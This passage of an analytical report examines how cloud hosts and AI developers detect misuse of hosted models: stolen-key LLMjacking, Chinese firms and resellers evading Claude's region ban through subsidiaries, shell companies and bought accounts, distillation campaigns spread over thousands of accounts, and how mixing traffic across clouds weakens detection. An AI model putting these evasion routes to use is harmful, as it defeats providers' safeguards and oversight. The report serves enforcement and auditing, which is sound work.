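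The host can also look for behaviour that rarely comes from a legitimate program. The attackers Permiso observed used permanent keys to call functions that normally run only when a person clicks through the AWS website, including the one that submits the use-case form. A rule that detects such calls would have flagged the attackers before they used a model, without anyone reading a prompt. If the host stores traffic, those records can help reveal thieves who avoid such mistakes.

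### Who pays the bill

The customer owes the money unless the host agrees to waive it. AWS's Customer Agreement, for instance, makes customers responsible for what happens under their accounts. None of the three hosts appears to publish a rule that entitles victims of LLMjacking to a refund, so victims have to ask for one without knowing whether they'll get it. By contrast, US law limits a cardholder's liability for fraudulent use of a credit card to $50.

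Google refunded $154,000 in three cases, according to Herm-an, who complained that victims shouldn't need a journalist's help to get their money back. These are the only refund figures to emerge, as AWS and Microsoft have apparently released none. Another Google customer, zanbezi, posted *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* on Google's developer forum, asking whether they had missed a way to escalate the case. A reply, evidently from Google's staff, pointed to the new spending caps and mentioned the ten-minute delay in reporting.

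If a host promised to refund all fraudulent charges, customers would have less reason to protect their keys, and dishonest ones could run up a bill and blame a thief. But customers can't control the host's delays or default limits. One reasonable compromise would be for customers to pay for fraudulent use up to the cap they chose and for the host to absorb the rest. With a $250 cap and a ten-minute delay, a victim of the faster attack would owe $250, and the host would bear the other $20,800 or so.

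The victim can lose access to its account as well as money. If a thief misuses a bank's cloud account and the host detects the misuse, the host may suspend the account. The bank then has to explain through the appeals process why its account was producing phishing emails or descriptions of child abuse. If the bank never turned on logging, it may have no record of its own to show that someone else wrote the prompts.

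## Barred customers, resellers and campaigns spread over many accounts

When a barred company opens an account through a foreign subsidiary, or a reseller passes other people's requests through accounts it controls, the host has to work out for itself that the customer is not who it seems. The people using the account are also paying for it, so nobody complains about the bill the way the victim of a stolen key eventually does.

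Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese users of Claude. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control wherever they operate. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic called itself the only frontier AI company to do so. Chinese companies therefore have more reason to disguise themselves when using Claude than when using other American models.

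### Access through foreign subsidiaries

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 2 July 2026 that Chinese companies were getting round the ban, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Ant, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had given employees corporate Claude accounts. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* explains that they reached these accounts through Ant's intranet, which is connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies used Microsoft's Azure through foreign subsidiaries.

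ifeng's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026) describes how the Azure route works. An engineer in China sends a request over the company's network to a subsidiary in Singapore, which forwards it to Claude on Azure and passes the answer back. Microsoft sees a Singapore company connecting from Singapore, and the request need not reveal who owns the company or where the engineer sits.

According to Free Press Journal's account of the report, these practices broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese law. Enforcement was therefore up to Anthropic and the cloud platforms. Anthropic replied that it prohibits "accessing or facilitating access to Claude in unsupported regions" and works with partners to find and ban accounts that do this. Five ByteDance employees said the company did not itself help them get access, according to now Finance's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026). The distinction is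 small, because ByteDance was paying for the subscriptions. Summaries of the report include no response from Ant or Microsoft.

Anthropic operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so it can look for such traffic itself. On Bedrock it would depend on AWS to notice.

### A hidden mark in Claude Code

Anthropic looks for signs of a user's location that remain after a request passes through another country, such as the time zone set on the user's computer. Singapore and China keep the same time, but a computer usually stores a named zone, such as Asia/Shanghai, that distinguishes them.

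The security researcher Adnane Khan found that Anthropic had built such a check into Claude Code, its programming tool. According to ifeng, the check dates from a version released in April 2026. It ran when a user had set the program to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's, as customers of resellers do. If the computer's time zone was on a list, the program changed the punctuation in the line that gives the model today's date, replacing hyphens with slashes and the apostrophe with a near-identical character. The altered line stayed in the request when the reseller forwarded it.

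This was a clever way to identify a reseller's account, but only a company that can read the prompt can see the mark, which on Bedrock would be AWS. The secrecy also lost Anthropic some trust. An Anthropic employee confirmed the check, called it an experiment from March and said the next version would remove it. Alibaba then told its staff to uninstall Anthropic's products by 10 July. *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) linked the decision to security concerns about the tracking.

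### The reseller market

Individuals and small companies without a foreign subsidiary can use a reseller. The customer sets their software to send requests to the reseller's server, which forwards each one through an account in a permitted country. Chinese users call these services "transfer stations". They work like the gateways used to sell access to stolen keys.

In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building said six of its roughly 30 tenants were token resellers. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports tens of thousands of resellers nationwide. IANS took that figure from a South Korean newspaper and doesn't say who counted the resellers, so it is weak evidence of the market's size.

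Resellers had registered Claude accounts with email addresses they had bought in bulk for earlier cryptocurrency ventures. As controls tightened, some set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States that signed enterprise agreements with Anthropic or AWS. A host would find such a company much harder to spot than a batch of free email addresses, because heavy use by many people is normal for a business customer.

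Identity checks have also created a trade in accounts advertised as verified. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED, which found Claude accounts for sale on the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu. After Anthropic began asking for identity documents in April, sellers on the messaging service Telegram offered accounts that had supposedly already passed the check. A check at sign-up can't prevent this, because the person who passes it can later give the password to someone else.

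Many of the buyers are engineers and academics who prefer Claude for writing code, and their work may be harmless. But the host can't tell them apart from a fraudster using the same reseller. If the host detects phishing and closes the account, every customer who shares it loses access, and the fraudster continues through the reseller's next account. The reseller can also read and keep everything its customers send. According to ifeng, the largest Chinese companies rarely use transfer stations because they fear leaking code and business plans.

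OpenAI's rule that intermediaries must get its approval will help with resellers that are willing to identify themselves, but the businesses in the Beijing office building have no reason to apply.

### The September 2026 closures

On 24 September 2026 the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported, in *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, that Anthropic had begun a new compliance sweep the week before and that many AWS and Microsoft customers in Greater China had lost their Claude accounts. Unnamed insiders told Leiphone that the sweep went further than earlier ones, and that an account was now likely to be closed if its actual user was in a barred region, wherever the account was registered.

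Leiphone reports that Anthropic caught one Singapore account because of the Mid-Autumn Festival. China moves working days around its public holidays, and some offices there were open on Sunday 20 September to make up for time off. Leiphone doesn't explain the method, but presumably the account was as busy that Sunday as on a normal working day, when most Singapore offices were closed. A company that routed its traffic through Singapore and set its computers to Singapore time could still be exposed by working on China's make-up days.

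More seriously, the insiders said that foreign clouds' sales staff in China had previously found people in Africa, the Americas and elsewhere to help open overseas accounts, so that customers could avoid the regional limits. If this is true, some of the hosts' own salespeople were helping customers deceive the hosts' checks. Leiphone doesn't say which company employed these staff, how many there were or whether their managers knew.

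Leiphone reported that some customers did not intend to pay their month-end bills because they could no longer use their accounts. It said the two clouds could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue in Greater China if these customers refused to pay.

The three claims don't have equal support:

| Claim | Support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic closed many accounts of AWS and Microsoft customers | Unnamed insiders; consistent with Anthropic's stated policy and earlier closures | No published number, and no explanation of how closures worked on Bedrock |
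| Sales staff helped open accounts abroad | Unnamed insiders only | No second source, document or named employee |
| Lost revenue could reach hundreds of millions of dollars | An estimate that depends on customers refusing to pay | No calculation, and no period stated |

No other outlet appears to have independently confirmed the claim about sales staff, and AWS, Microsoft and Anthropic don't appear to have responded to it publicly. The reports that shell companies signed agreements with AWS make it more plausible that barred users reached Claude through cloud platforms, but they don't show that anyone at AWS helped.

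Anthropic's revenue provides a rough check on Leiphone's figure of $300 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that customers Anthropic had identified as breaking any of its rules provided 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion in revenue from January to September, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month. If the two clouds lost $300 million from one month's unpaid bills, that would equal about 5% of Anthropic's monthly revenue, nearly as much as all known violators normally provide. The comparison is loose because the clouds' revenue is not the same as Anthropic's, but Leiphone's figure looks high for one month and more believable as the cost of losing these customers for longer.

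It is also unclear whether the closures reached Bedrock, where Anthropic would have needed AWS to act.

### Distillation campaigns

Some barred users want to train models on Claude's answers. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build a competitor.

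Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation attacks. Together they allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. In June, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba's Qwen AI lab.

| Alleged operator | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked the traffic |
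|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million, through hundreds of accounts | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | 29 million, through about 25,000 accounts | Not reported |

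The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and the June campaign about 1,160. A programmer could easily send that many in ordinary work, so a limit on each account's usage would have stopped little of this activity. DeepSeek's alleged total was less than a third of the number of calls made in eight hours by the attacker linked to Jet Night.

The prompts also looked like those many honest customers write. Anthropic gives the example of instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. This became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other prompts were written to make Claude set out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward its own model during training.

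Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

At least some of this kind of traffic runs through the clouds. Anthropic says the companies bought access from proxy services, which spread their accounts over Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. One service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic did not say how much of each February campaign went through a cloud, or which clouds were involved. News reports of its letter about the June campaign don't mention clouds.

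Outsiders can't check the accusations in detail, because Anthropic published its conclusions and methods but not its logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and used the disclosure to argue for US controls on chip exports. The accusation against DeepSeek has some independent support. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* describes a memo from earlier that month in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from. Anthropic also says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

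By October, Anthropic had become faster at closing such accounts. According to TMTPost, Anthropic reported banning tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after the activity began. In tests for particular distillation behaviours, its new two-stage classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of requests. That error rate is at least as low as the one in the earlier invented example, but Anthropic would still need to look for repeated behaviour before banning an account.

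### What each provider can see

A company that can link accounts can detect much fainter signs of misuse. In the earlier example, 100 harmful requests came from 100 accounts with 1,000 requests each, and each account had about two flags, too few to stand out. Suppose the host discovers that all 100 accounts share a few payment cards. Together they have sent 100,000 requests, which should produce about 100 false flags, but the host finds 199 flags.

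The number of false flags varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number. Here that square root is 10. The 99 extra flags are about ten times that, so the host can be nearly certain that something is wrong.

Suppose a reseller controls the accounts, spreads them evenly over three clouds and the developer's API, and mixes in nine harmless requests from other customers for each request in the original example. The table compares what one provider would see with what all four could see together.

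| Accounts examined together | False flags expected | Extra flags from misuse | Extra flags compared with normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account, no mixing | 1 | 1 | 1 times |
| 25 accounts at one provider, no mixing | 25 | 25 | 5 times |
| 100 accounts at four providers, no mixing | 100 | 99 | 10 times |
| 25 accounts at one provider, with mixing | 250 | 25 | 1.6 times |
| 100 accounts at four providers, with mixing | 1,000 | 99 | 3.1 times |

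With mixing, a single provider would see an increase that often happens by chance, but the four together would see one rare enough to investigate. Combining four equal shares doubles the strength of the evidence, because the combined data contain four times the misuse but only twice the random variation.

In practice, no company can see activity across all the platforms. Each host can examine only its own, and Anthropic can't combine their records because it receives no prompts or outputs from Bedrock. A reseller that also offers GPT and Gemini models spreads its customers' work over several developers. A harmful project can also be divided into requests that each look permitted, so a provider that receives only some of them may find no violation.

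### Sharing information and its legal limits

Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. An indicator might be an IP address, a payment detail or a distinctive pattern of requests seen in a confirmed campaign. A host that receives one can search its own records for it without seeing anyone's prompts. The main weakness of indicators is that they go out of date. A reseller that loses an account opens another, and an IP address it used a week ago may now belong to an innocent business.

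Privacy law restricts this sharing but doesn't ban it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an internet address or card number can count as personal data. Fraud prevention is a legitimate interest under the regulation, and it can justify using such data if the use is necessary and people's own interests don't outweigh it. Sharing a list of addresses from a confirmed phishing operation would probably meet that test. It would be much harder to justify sharing a list of everyone whose computer is set to Shanghai time, because most of those people would have done nothing wrong.

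Competition law is a greater obstacle when the suspected abuser is a rival. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, and threat indicators contain no information about prices or business plans. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies that distil their models. If they agreed to refuse service to one of those companies, a court might treat the agreement as a collective boycott. Sharing the evidence and letting each company decide under its own terms would be safer. Their decisions may then differ. For example, another developer could accept a Singapore subsidiary that Anthropic bars.

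Jointly investigating a particular case requires companies to share less data. If Anthropic asked AWS to look for one network of accounts, AWS could act on what it found without returning a list of customers. Anthropic has already worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a related problem, proposing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, although information about flaws in models is less sensitive than information about customers. Investigations take staff time, so this approach suits a network of 20,000 accounts better than a single fraudster. The investigators should also be separate from the sales teams, which would like to know what a rival's customers are spending.

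A common customer identifier would let different hosts recognise the same business. Finance already has one, the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies whose public record can include the parent company. If hosts required it for their most capable models, they could catch some subsidiaries that break the ownership rule. But a company that hides its owners from the host would hide them from the register too. For individuals, the identifier would have to be something like a passport number, which hosts could use to piece together a person's activity across every service. Catching resellers doesn't justify that loss of privacy, especially as they can evade the check by paying other people to lend their names.

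Hosts could get part of the benefit with private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. AWS and Microsoft, for example, might compare the payment cards behind accounts they had suspended for serious abuse. A match would be a reason to look more closely, but not proof, because an accountant may pay for several unrelated clients with one card.

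Any such system also needs a way to correct mistakes. If AWS suspended an honest Singapore business because of a tip from Anthropic, the business would appeal to AWS, which might have only a card number and Anthropic's claim to go on. AWS would have to either tell the customer that the accusation came from Anthropic or get Anthropic's evidence and review it.

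## What published enforcement reports show

Outsiders seldom learn when AWS wrongly suspends an honest business, and they cannot see the abusers it misses. To judge how well a cloud platform polices its customers, they have to rely on what companies publish. Some companies publish totals of banned accounts, some give the number of reports they made to child protection organisations, and some describe single cases in detail.

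### What the companies count

Anthropic publishes the largest figure, reporting on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

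Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. It may have more users, more abuse or better detection, and it now lists more grounds for a ban. In August 2025 the page mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. By January 2026 Anthropic had added its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for a ban. The total therefore counts a programmer who signs up from Shanghai to write harmless code the same as someone who writes ransomware. It also counts accounts rather than people, so a reseller who loses 20,000 accounts adds 20,000 to the total.

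Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. A year earlier the share was about 3% (1,000 out of 35,000). Anthropic may be making more mistakes, reviewing appeals more generously, or banning more people on grounds they can disprove with a document, such as where they live.

The number of mistaken bans is unknown because most banned users don't appeal. It is 42,000 if every ban Anthropic didn't overturn was correct, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones.

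Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the bans affected people who use Claude through a cloud platform. Users have to log in to claude.ai with the banned account to appeal, but Bedrock customers' accounts are with AWS, so the total probably includes few Bedrock customers, if any.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many reports of child sexual abuse material they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports and Anthropic lists 15,079. This eightfold difference doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's users behave worse, because OpenAI's products generate images, Claude replies in text, and the companies have different numbers of users. The companies may also count differently. In an earlier report, OpenAI explained that it may file several reports about one user or image and that its total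 includes supplementary reports, so the number of reports can exceed the number of people reported.

Anthropic made 12,614 of its reports after matching an image to a known one, 2,018 after a classifier found apparently new material, and 193 for grooming, trafficking and similar conduct. It says it uses these tools on its own services. AWS checks the images on Bedrock, so Anthropic's figures provide no information about Bedrock.

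OpenAI also publishes detailed accounts of individual operations, such as *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), which covers one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russian operators set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. The recruits apparently believed the centre was genuine, and they wrote much of its published material. OpenAI's classifiers could not have detected that part of the operation. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers a similar case from August, in which some of the researchers a think tank claimed as its own said the claim was false. Both reports concern ChatGPT accounts, not customers of a cloud platform.

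Google's study of stolen keys is also a collection of cases. Such reports help defenders recognise a method of attack, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

Microsoft publishes many figures about AI safety, but most don't measure enforcement against customers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts over 11,000 submissions to its security response centre in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. These submissions report problems with Microsoft's products, and Microsoft classed 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability". A researcher who reports a new jailbreak adds to the count even if no customer has used it. The chapter on monitoring and incident response doesn't give the number of customers Microsoft warned, slowed down or suspended.

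Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report covers cybercrime more broadly. The 2025 edition included a case study of Storm-2139, the group that used stolen Azure keys (Microsoft, 2025). In the introduction to the 2026 edition, Microsoft (2026) cites 165 trillion security signals a day and 5.2 billion screened emails. In an online summary, Microsoft (2026) warns that attackers "steal AI serving capacity", but the key figures there cover intrusions, phishing and impersonation. In a separate leaflet, Microsoft (2026) says it blocks 1.6 million attempts an hour to create fake accounts. That would be 14 billion a year, more than the number of people alive, so most of the attempts must come from programs that try repeatedly.

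Amazon publishes a yearly report on child sexual abuse material across all its businesses. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its search engine and the platforms that the EU classes as very large, such as YouTube, but not the AI models on Google Cloud.

The table compares all the reports on the same questions. It covers the chapter on monitoring and incident response in the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* and the online summary of the *Digital Defense Report*.

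| Publication | Accounts acted on | Total accounts | Share on clouds | Time to detection | Mistaken suspensions | Appeals | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bans, first half of 2026 | 11.4 million | Absent | Absent | Absent | Only the 42,000 overturned | 398,000 | Absent |
| OpenAI, child safety figures | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
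| Microsoft, responsible AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft, digital defense | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Amazon, child abuse material, 2025 | 3,069 on Amazon Photos; 133 after hotline notices | Absent | Absent | 1.22 days, but counted from a hotline's notice | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Google, EU report | Cloud models not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
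| Case reports by OpenAI and Google | Selected cases | Outside their scope | Outside their scope | Selected cases at most | Outside their scope | Outside their scope | Selected cases at most |

The closest figure to a detection time in these reports is Amazon's 1.22 days. But Amazon counts from when a hotline notifies it of the material, which may already have been there for months.

### Why 1,000 bans fit almost any catch rate

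The catch rate is the share of abusive accounts that a host catches. A host that bans 1,000 accounts in a year, all of them correctly, still can't calculate this rate because it doesn't know how many abusive accounts it missed.

| | Abusive accounts that existed | Banned | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective host | 1,111 | 1,000 | 111 | 90% |
| Ineffective host | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

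The two hosts would publish identical reports. Each could fill its report with impressive cases, since either could pick the best from 1,000.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the number of bans doubles, the host may be catching twice the share of abusers, or there may be twice as many abusers. Anthropic's nearly eightfold increase could reflect both, along with the wider grounds for bans. A fall in bans could mean that abusers have given up or that they have learned to avoid detection.

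Mistaken bans make a host look more effective than it is. If 100 of the ineffective host's 1,000 bans were of innocent customers, it caught only 900 abusers and its catch rate was 9%. It could ban more people simply by lowering its threshold, and a reader who measured vigilance by the number of bans would think it had improved.

Case studies are also biased because they describe only abusers who were caught. If a host is good at spotting bulk phishing but poor at spotting slow, careful intrusions, its reports will contain many phishing cases, and a reader could easily conclude that criminals prefer phishing.

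### How to estimate the missing figure

The most direct way to measure a host's catch rate is to plant test accounts that imitate misuse and count how many the host catches. Suppose testers run 100 such accounts and the host acts against 30. The estimated catch rate is 30%, give or take about 9 percentage points. If the host also rightly banned 1,000 real accounts that year, there were probably about 3,300 abusive accounts in total, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800. That estimate is imprecise, but far better than not knowing whether there were 1,111 or 10,000.

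Testers can also use planted accounts to measure the time to detection, because they know when the misuse began. Researchers have done this on a very small scale by deliberately leaking keys. Permiso's test used only one account, so it gave a single detection date, which isn't enough to calculate a rate.

The estimate applies to real abusers only if the test accounts behave like them, and testers can copy only known methods. A host may also catch most attempts to get weapons information but few attempts at fraud, so it would need a separate detection rate for each. Outside testers need the host's permission to avoid breaking its terms. The staff who review suspicious accounts must not know which ones are tests.

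An outside auditor could instead tell the two hosts above apart by examining a modest random sample of the accounts each host did not flag. If each host has a million accounts, the ineffective one has 9,000 abusers among the 999,000 accounts it did not flag, and an auditor who examined 1,000 of those at random would expect to find nine. The effective host has only 111 abusers among its 999,000, and the same audit would have about a one in ten chance of finding any.

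The auditor needs to read customers' prompts, but AWS doesn't store them for most models on Bedrock. It does store them for Claude Fable, though the auditor would have to read the prompts of many innocent customers. Asking for consent would bias the sample, because abusers would refuse. Even with the full text, the auditor would have trouble telling a criminal from a security tester.

Hosts can also use incidents that other people found first to estimate how much abuse occurred. Suppose police, victims and journalists identify 50 abusive accounts, and the host's records show that it had already banned 20 of them. That suggests the host catches 40% of abusive accounts. If it made 1,000 correct bans in total, about 2,500 abusive accounts would have existed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many in a second catch are already marked.

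The biologists' capture-recapture method assumes that victims' complaints and classifiers' flags are independent, and here they probably aren't. Conspicuous criminals are easier for both victims and classifiers to notice, which makes the host look better at catching misuse than it is. But an early ban may prevent the harm that would have led a victim to complain, which makes the host look worse. The estimate is therefore rough, and it is more useful if the host publishes it every year.

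Platforms already get information about misuse from outsiders, which they could compare with their own enforcement records. Journalists, for example, alerted Microsoft to the Israeli intelligence unit's use of Azure, and police ask platforms for user data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for users' content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. Some of these requests will not have concerned misuse of a model. For those that did, OpenAI could count how often it had already banned the user.

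Microsoft has shown that a host can search its records after a tip. Outside researchers found that attackers could use its Copilot assistant to open files without leaving the usual entry in an audit log. Microsoft could check whether this had happened only because it had another set of logs that did record the activity. It analysed more than 90 million entries and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

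### Amazon's million reports

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material in 2025, the vast majority of them from Amazon. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* put the totals at 67,000 for 2024 and 4,700 for 2023. The increase made it look as though AI had caused a surge in abuse, with Amazon at the centre.

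Amazon had been scanning material from outside sources before training its own models on it. It told NCMEC almost nothing about where the images came from, so the police had no suspect to look for. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, said that other companies' AI-related reports contained usable information, but called Amazon's "inactionable". Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. It also said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives.

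Amazon's staff later reviewed the images. In its report on 2025, Amazon states that it confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports from the scan and retracted the other 99.60% as false positives. The apparent surge was therefore mostly due to a fault in Amazon's detection. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material, and it says it has greatly reduced false positives in 2026.

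Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.06% of them. That rate is lower than in the earlier hypothetical example, but nearly all the flags were still wrong. Matching known images is usually more reliable, but only if the system requires a close match.

A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because a developer loses very little by discarding a million innocent pictures out of billions. But when each flag becomes a report to NCMEC, false flags burden other people. A host that judged its customers by the same threshold would suspend about 250 innocent people for each guilty one.

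The table below divides Amazon's 2025 reports by source. The figure for other sources is the total minus the other rows, assuming each image or hotline notice led to one report.

| Origin | Reports filed | Left after retractions |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of training data from the public web | 1,098,047 | 4,376 |
| Amazon Photos | 21,437 | 21,437 |
| Notices from hotlines | 595 | 595 |
| All other sources | 92 | 92 |
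| Total | 1,120,171 | 26,500 |

Amazon's million reports contain almost no information about how customers misuse Bedrock. The images came from public websites, not from customers' prompts or a model's output. Amazon found them before it trained the models, so nobody could have made them with those models. The reports don't identify any customers or accounts.

Amazon's report on 2025 doesn't mention Bedrock. A year earlier, Amazon had said that Bedrock automatically detects, rejects and reports known abuse images. But the company gave one combined figure of 30,744 items for its training data and the models it hosts, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how many came from Bedrock.

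The 92 remaining reports also don't establish that Bedrock has hardly any misuse of this kind. Some of the hotline notices may have concerned Bedrock, and possibly none of the 92 reports did. Matching also misses new images and written descriptions, such as the role-play that thieves produced with Permiso's key. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models generated abuse material, but many of the models on Bedrock belong to other companies.

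Amazon gives one figure for its cloud customers. They resolved 91% of the problems raised in hotline notices without further action by AWS. The figure covers everything AWS hosts, including ordinary websites and stored files.

### What the law requires hosts to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online intermediaries, except small companies, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15, the reports must cover orders from authorities, notices of illegal content, the company's own enforcement and complaints about its decisions. Companies must also describe their automated tools and indicate how often those tools are wrong.

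Cloud companies already file transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers 2025 under Article 15. Snowflake, which sells cloud data storage, has separate parts in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) for notices, automated tools, and "Appeals and recidivism" (repeat offending). The EU therefore has a standard form for several figures missing from the companies' voluntary reports.

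The form probably doesn't have to include customers who misuse a model through an API. The DSA applies to services that transmit or store information for their users. A cloud drive clearly stores files at the request of the people who upload them. But when someone sends a prompt to Bedrock, the model generates new text, and for most models AWS keeps neither the prompt nor the answer. If AWS does keep the text to look for abuse, it does so for its own purposes. A regulator could still argue that some features of an AI platform, such as storage for customers' files, count as hosting.

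Developers have taken a narrow view of what they must report. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its chat service, from May to December 2025. Its overview doesn't mention Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms, and Anthropic notes that the EU's form doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. OpenAI prepared its *Transparency Report 2025* under Article 15 of the act and Article 24, which sets extra duties for online platforms. These choices reflect each company's reading of the law, which doesn't bind regulators or courts.

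The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, and California requires similar reports of critical safety incidents. Both laws apply mainly to developers, so a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model may not have to report anything. The laws also require reports to officials, not public counts, and an ordinary phishing operation would probably not be serious enough to report.

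US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but it doesn't require them to search for it. A company that searches less will therefore report less, which may make it look safer. Outside this area, US law doesn't appear to require the three hosts to publish how many AI customers they suspend.

### What outside evaluators have been allowed to check

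Of the three hosts, Microsoft describes the most extensive outside testing. In the year to June 2026, it worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It also has agreements with government bodies in the US and UK, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute. Microsoft says their evaluators can examine how its models and systems behave when someone tries to misuse them or get round their safeguards.

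Such a test measures how often a safeguard stops a particular request. It doesn't measure whether Microsoft would notice a customer who keeps trying, how long that would take, or whether Microsoft would suspend the right account. The tests that government researchers ran on Anthropic's safeguards after the June export control order likewise measured what the model would answer.

Microsoft Foundry also has a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The auditor checks that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks and follows them. A host that caught 10% of misuse could pass if it documented its monitoring well.

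The evaluators could also test how well Microsoft catches misuse, without seeing any real customer's prompts. The UK institute's staff already try to get past safeguards, so Microsoft could give them ordinary customer accounts on Foundry without telling its abuse reviewers which accounts they are. The institute could then publish how many of the accounts Microsoft caught and how long it took. To avoid revealing Microsoft's detection thresholds, it could leave out what the test accounts did.

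## What hosts gain and lose by enforcing

If the UK institute ran such a test, Microsoft would learn how much misuse it was missing and would have to decide whether catching more was worth the money. A host that enforces its rules spends staff time and loses sales, while most of the harm from not enforcing them falls on other people, such as those who receive the phishing emails.

### The pressures on a host

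Customers pay for what they use, so an abuser who sends many requests and pays on time looks like a good customer. Newsroom America reported in October 2026 that AWS's sales had grown 39% to an annual rate of $184 billion. A customer who pays $300,000 a year provides less than two millionths of that, so losing one would hardly affect AWS as a whole. It might matter to the salesperson who manages the account, which would help explain why sales staff in China helped barred customers open accounts abroad, if that unconfirmed claim is true. Losing a whole group of customers would matter more. Customers that Anthropic had flagged for breaking its rules brought in 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue.

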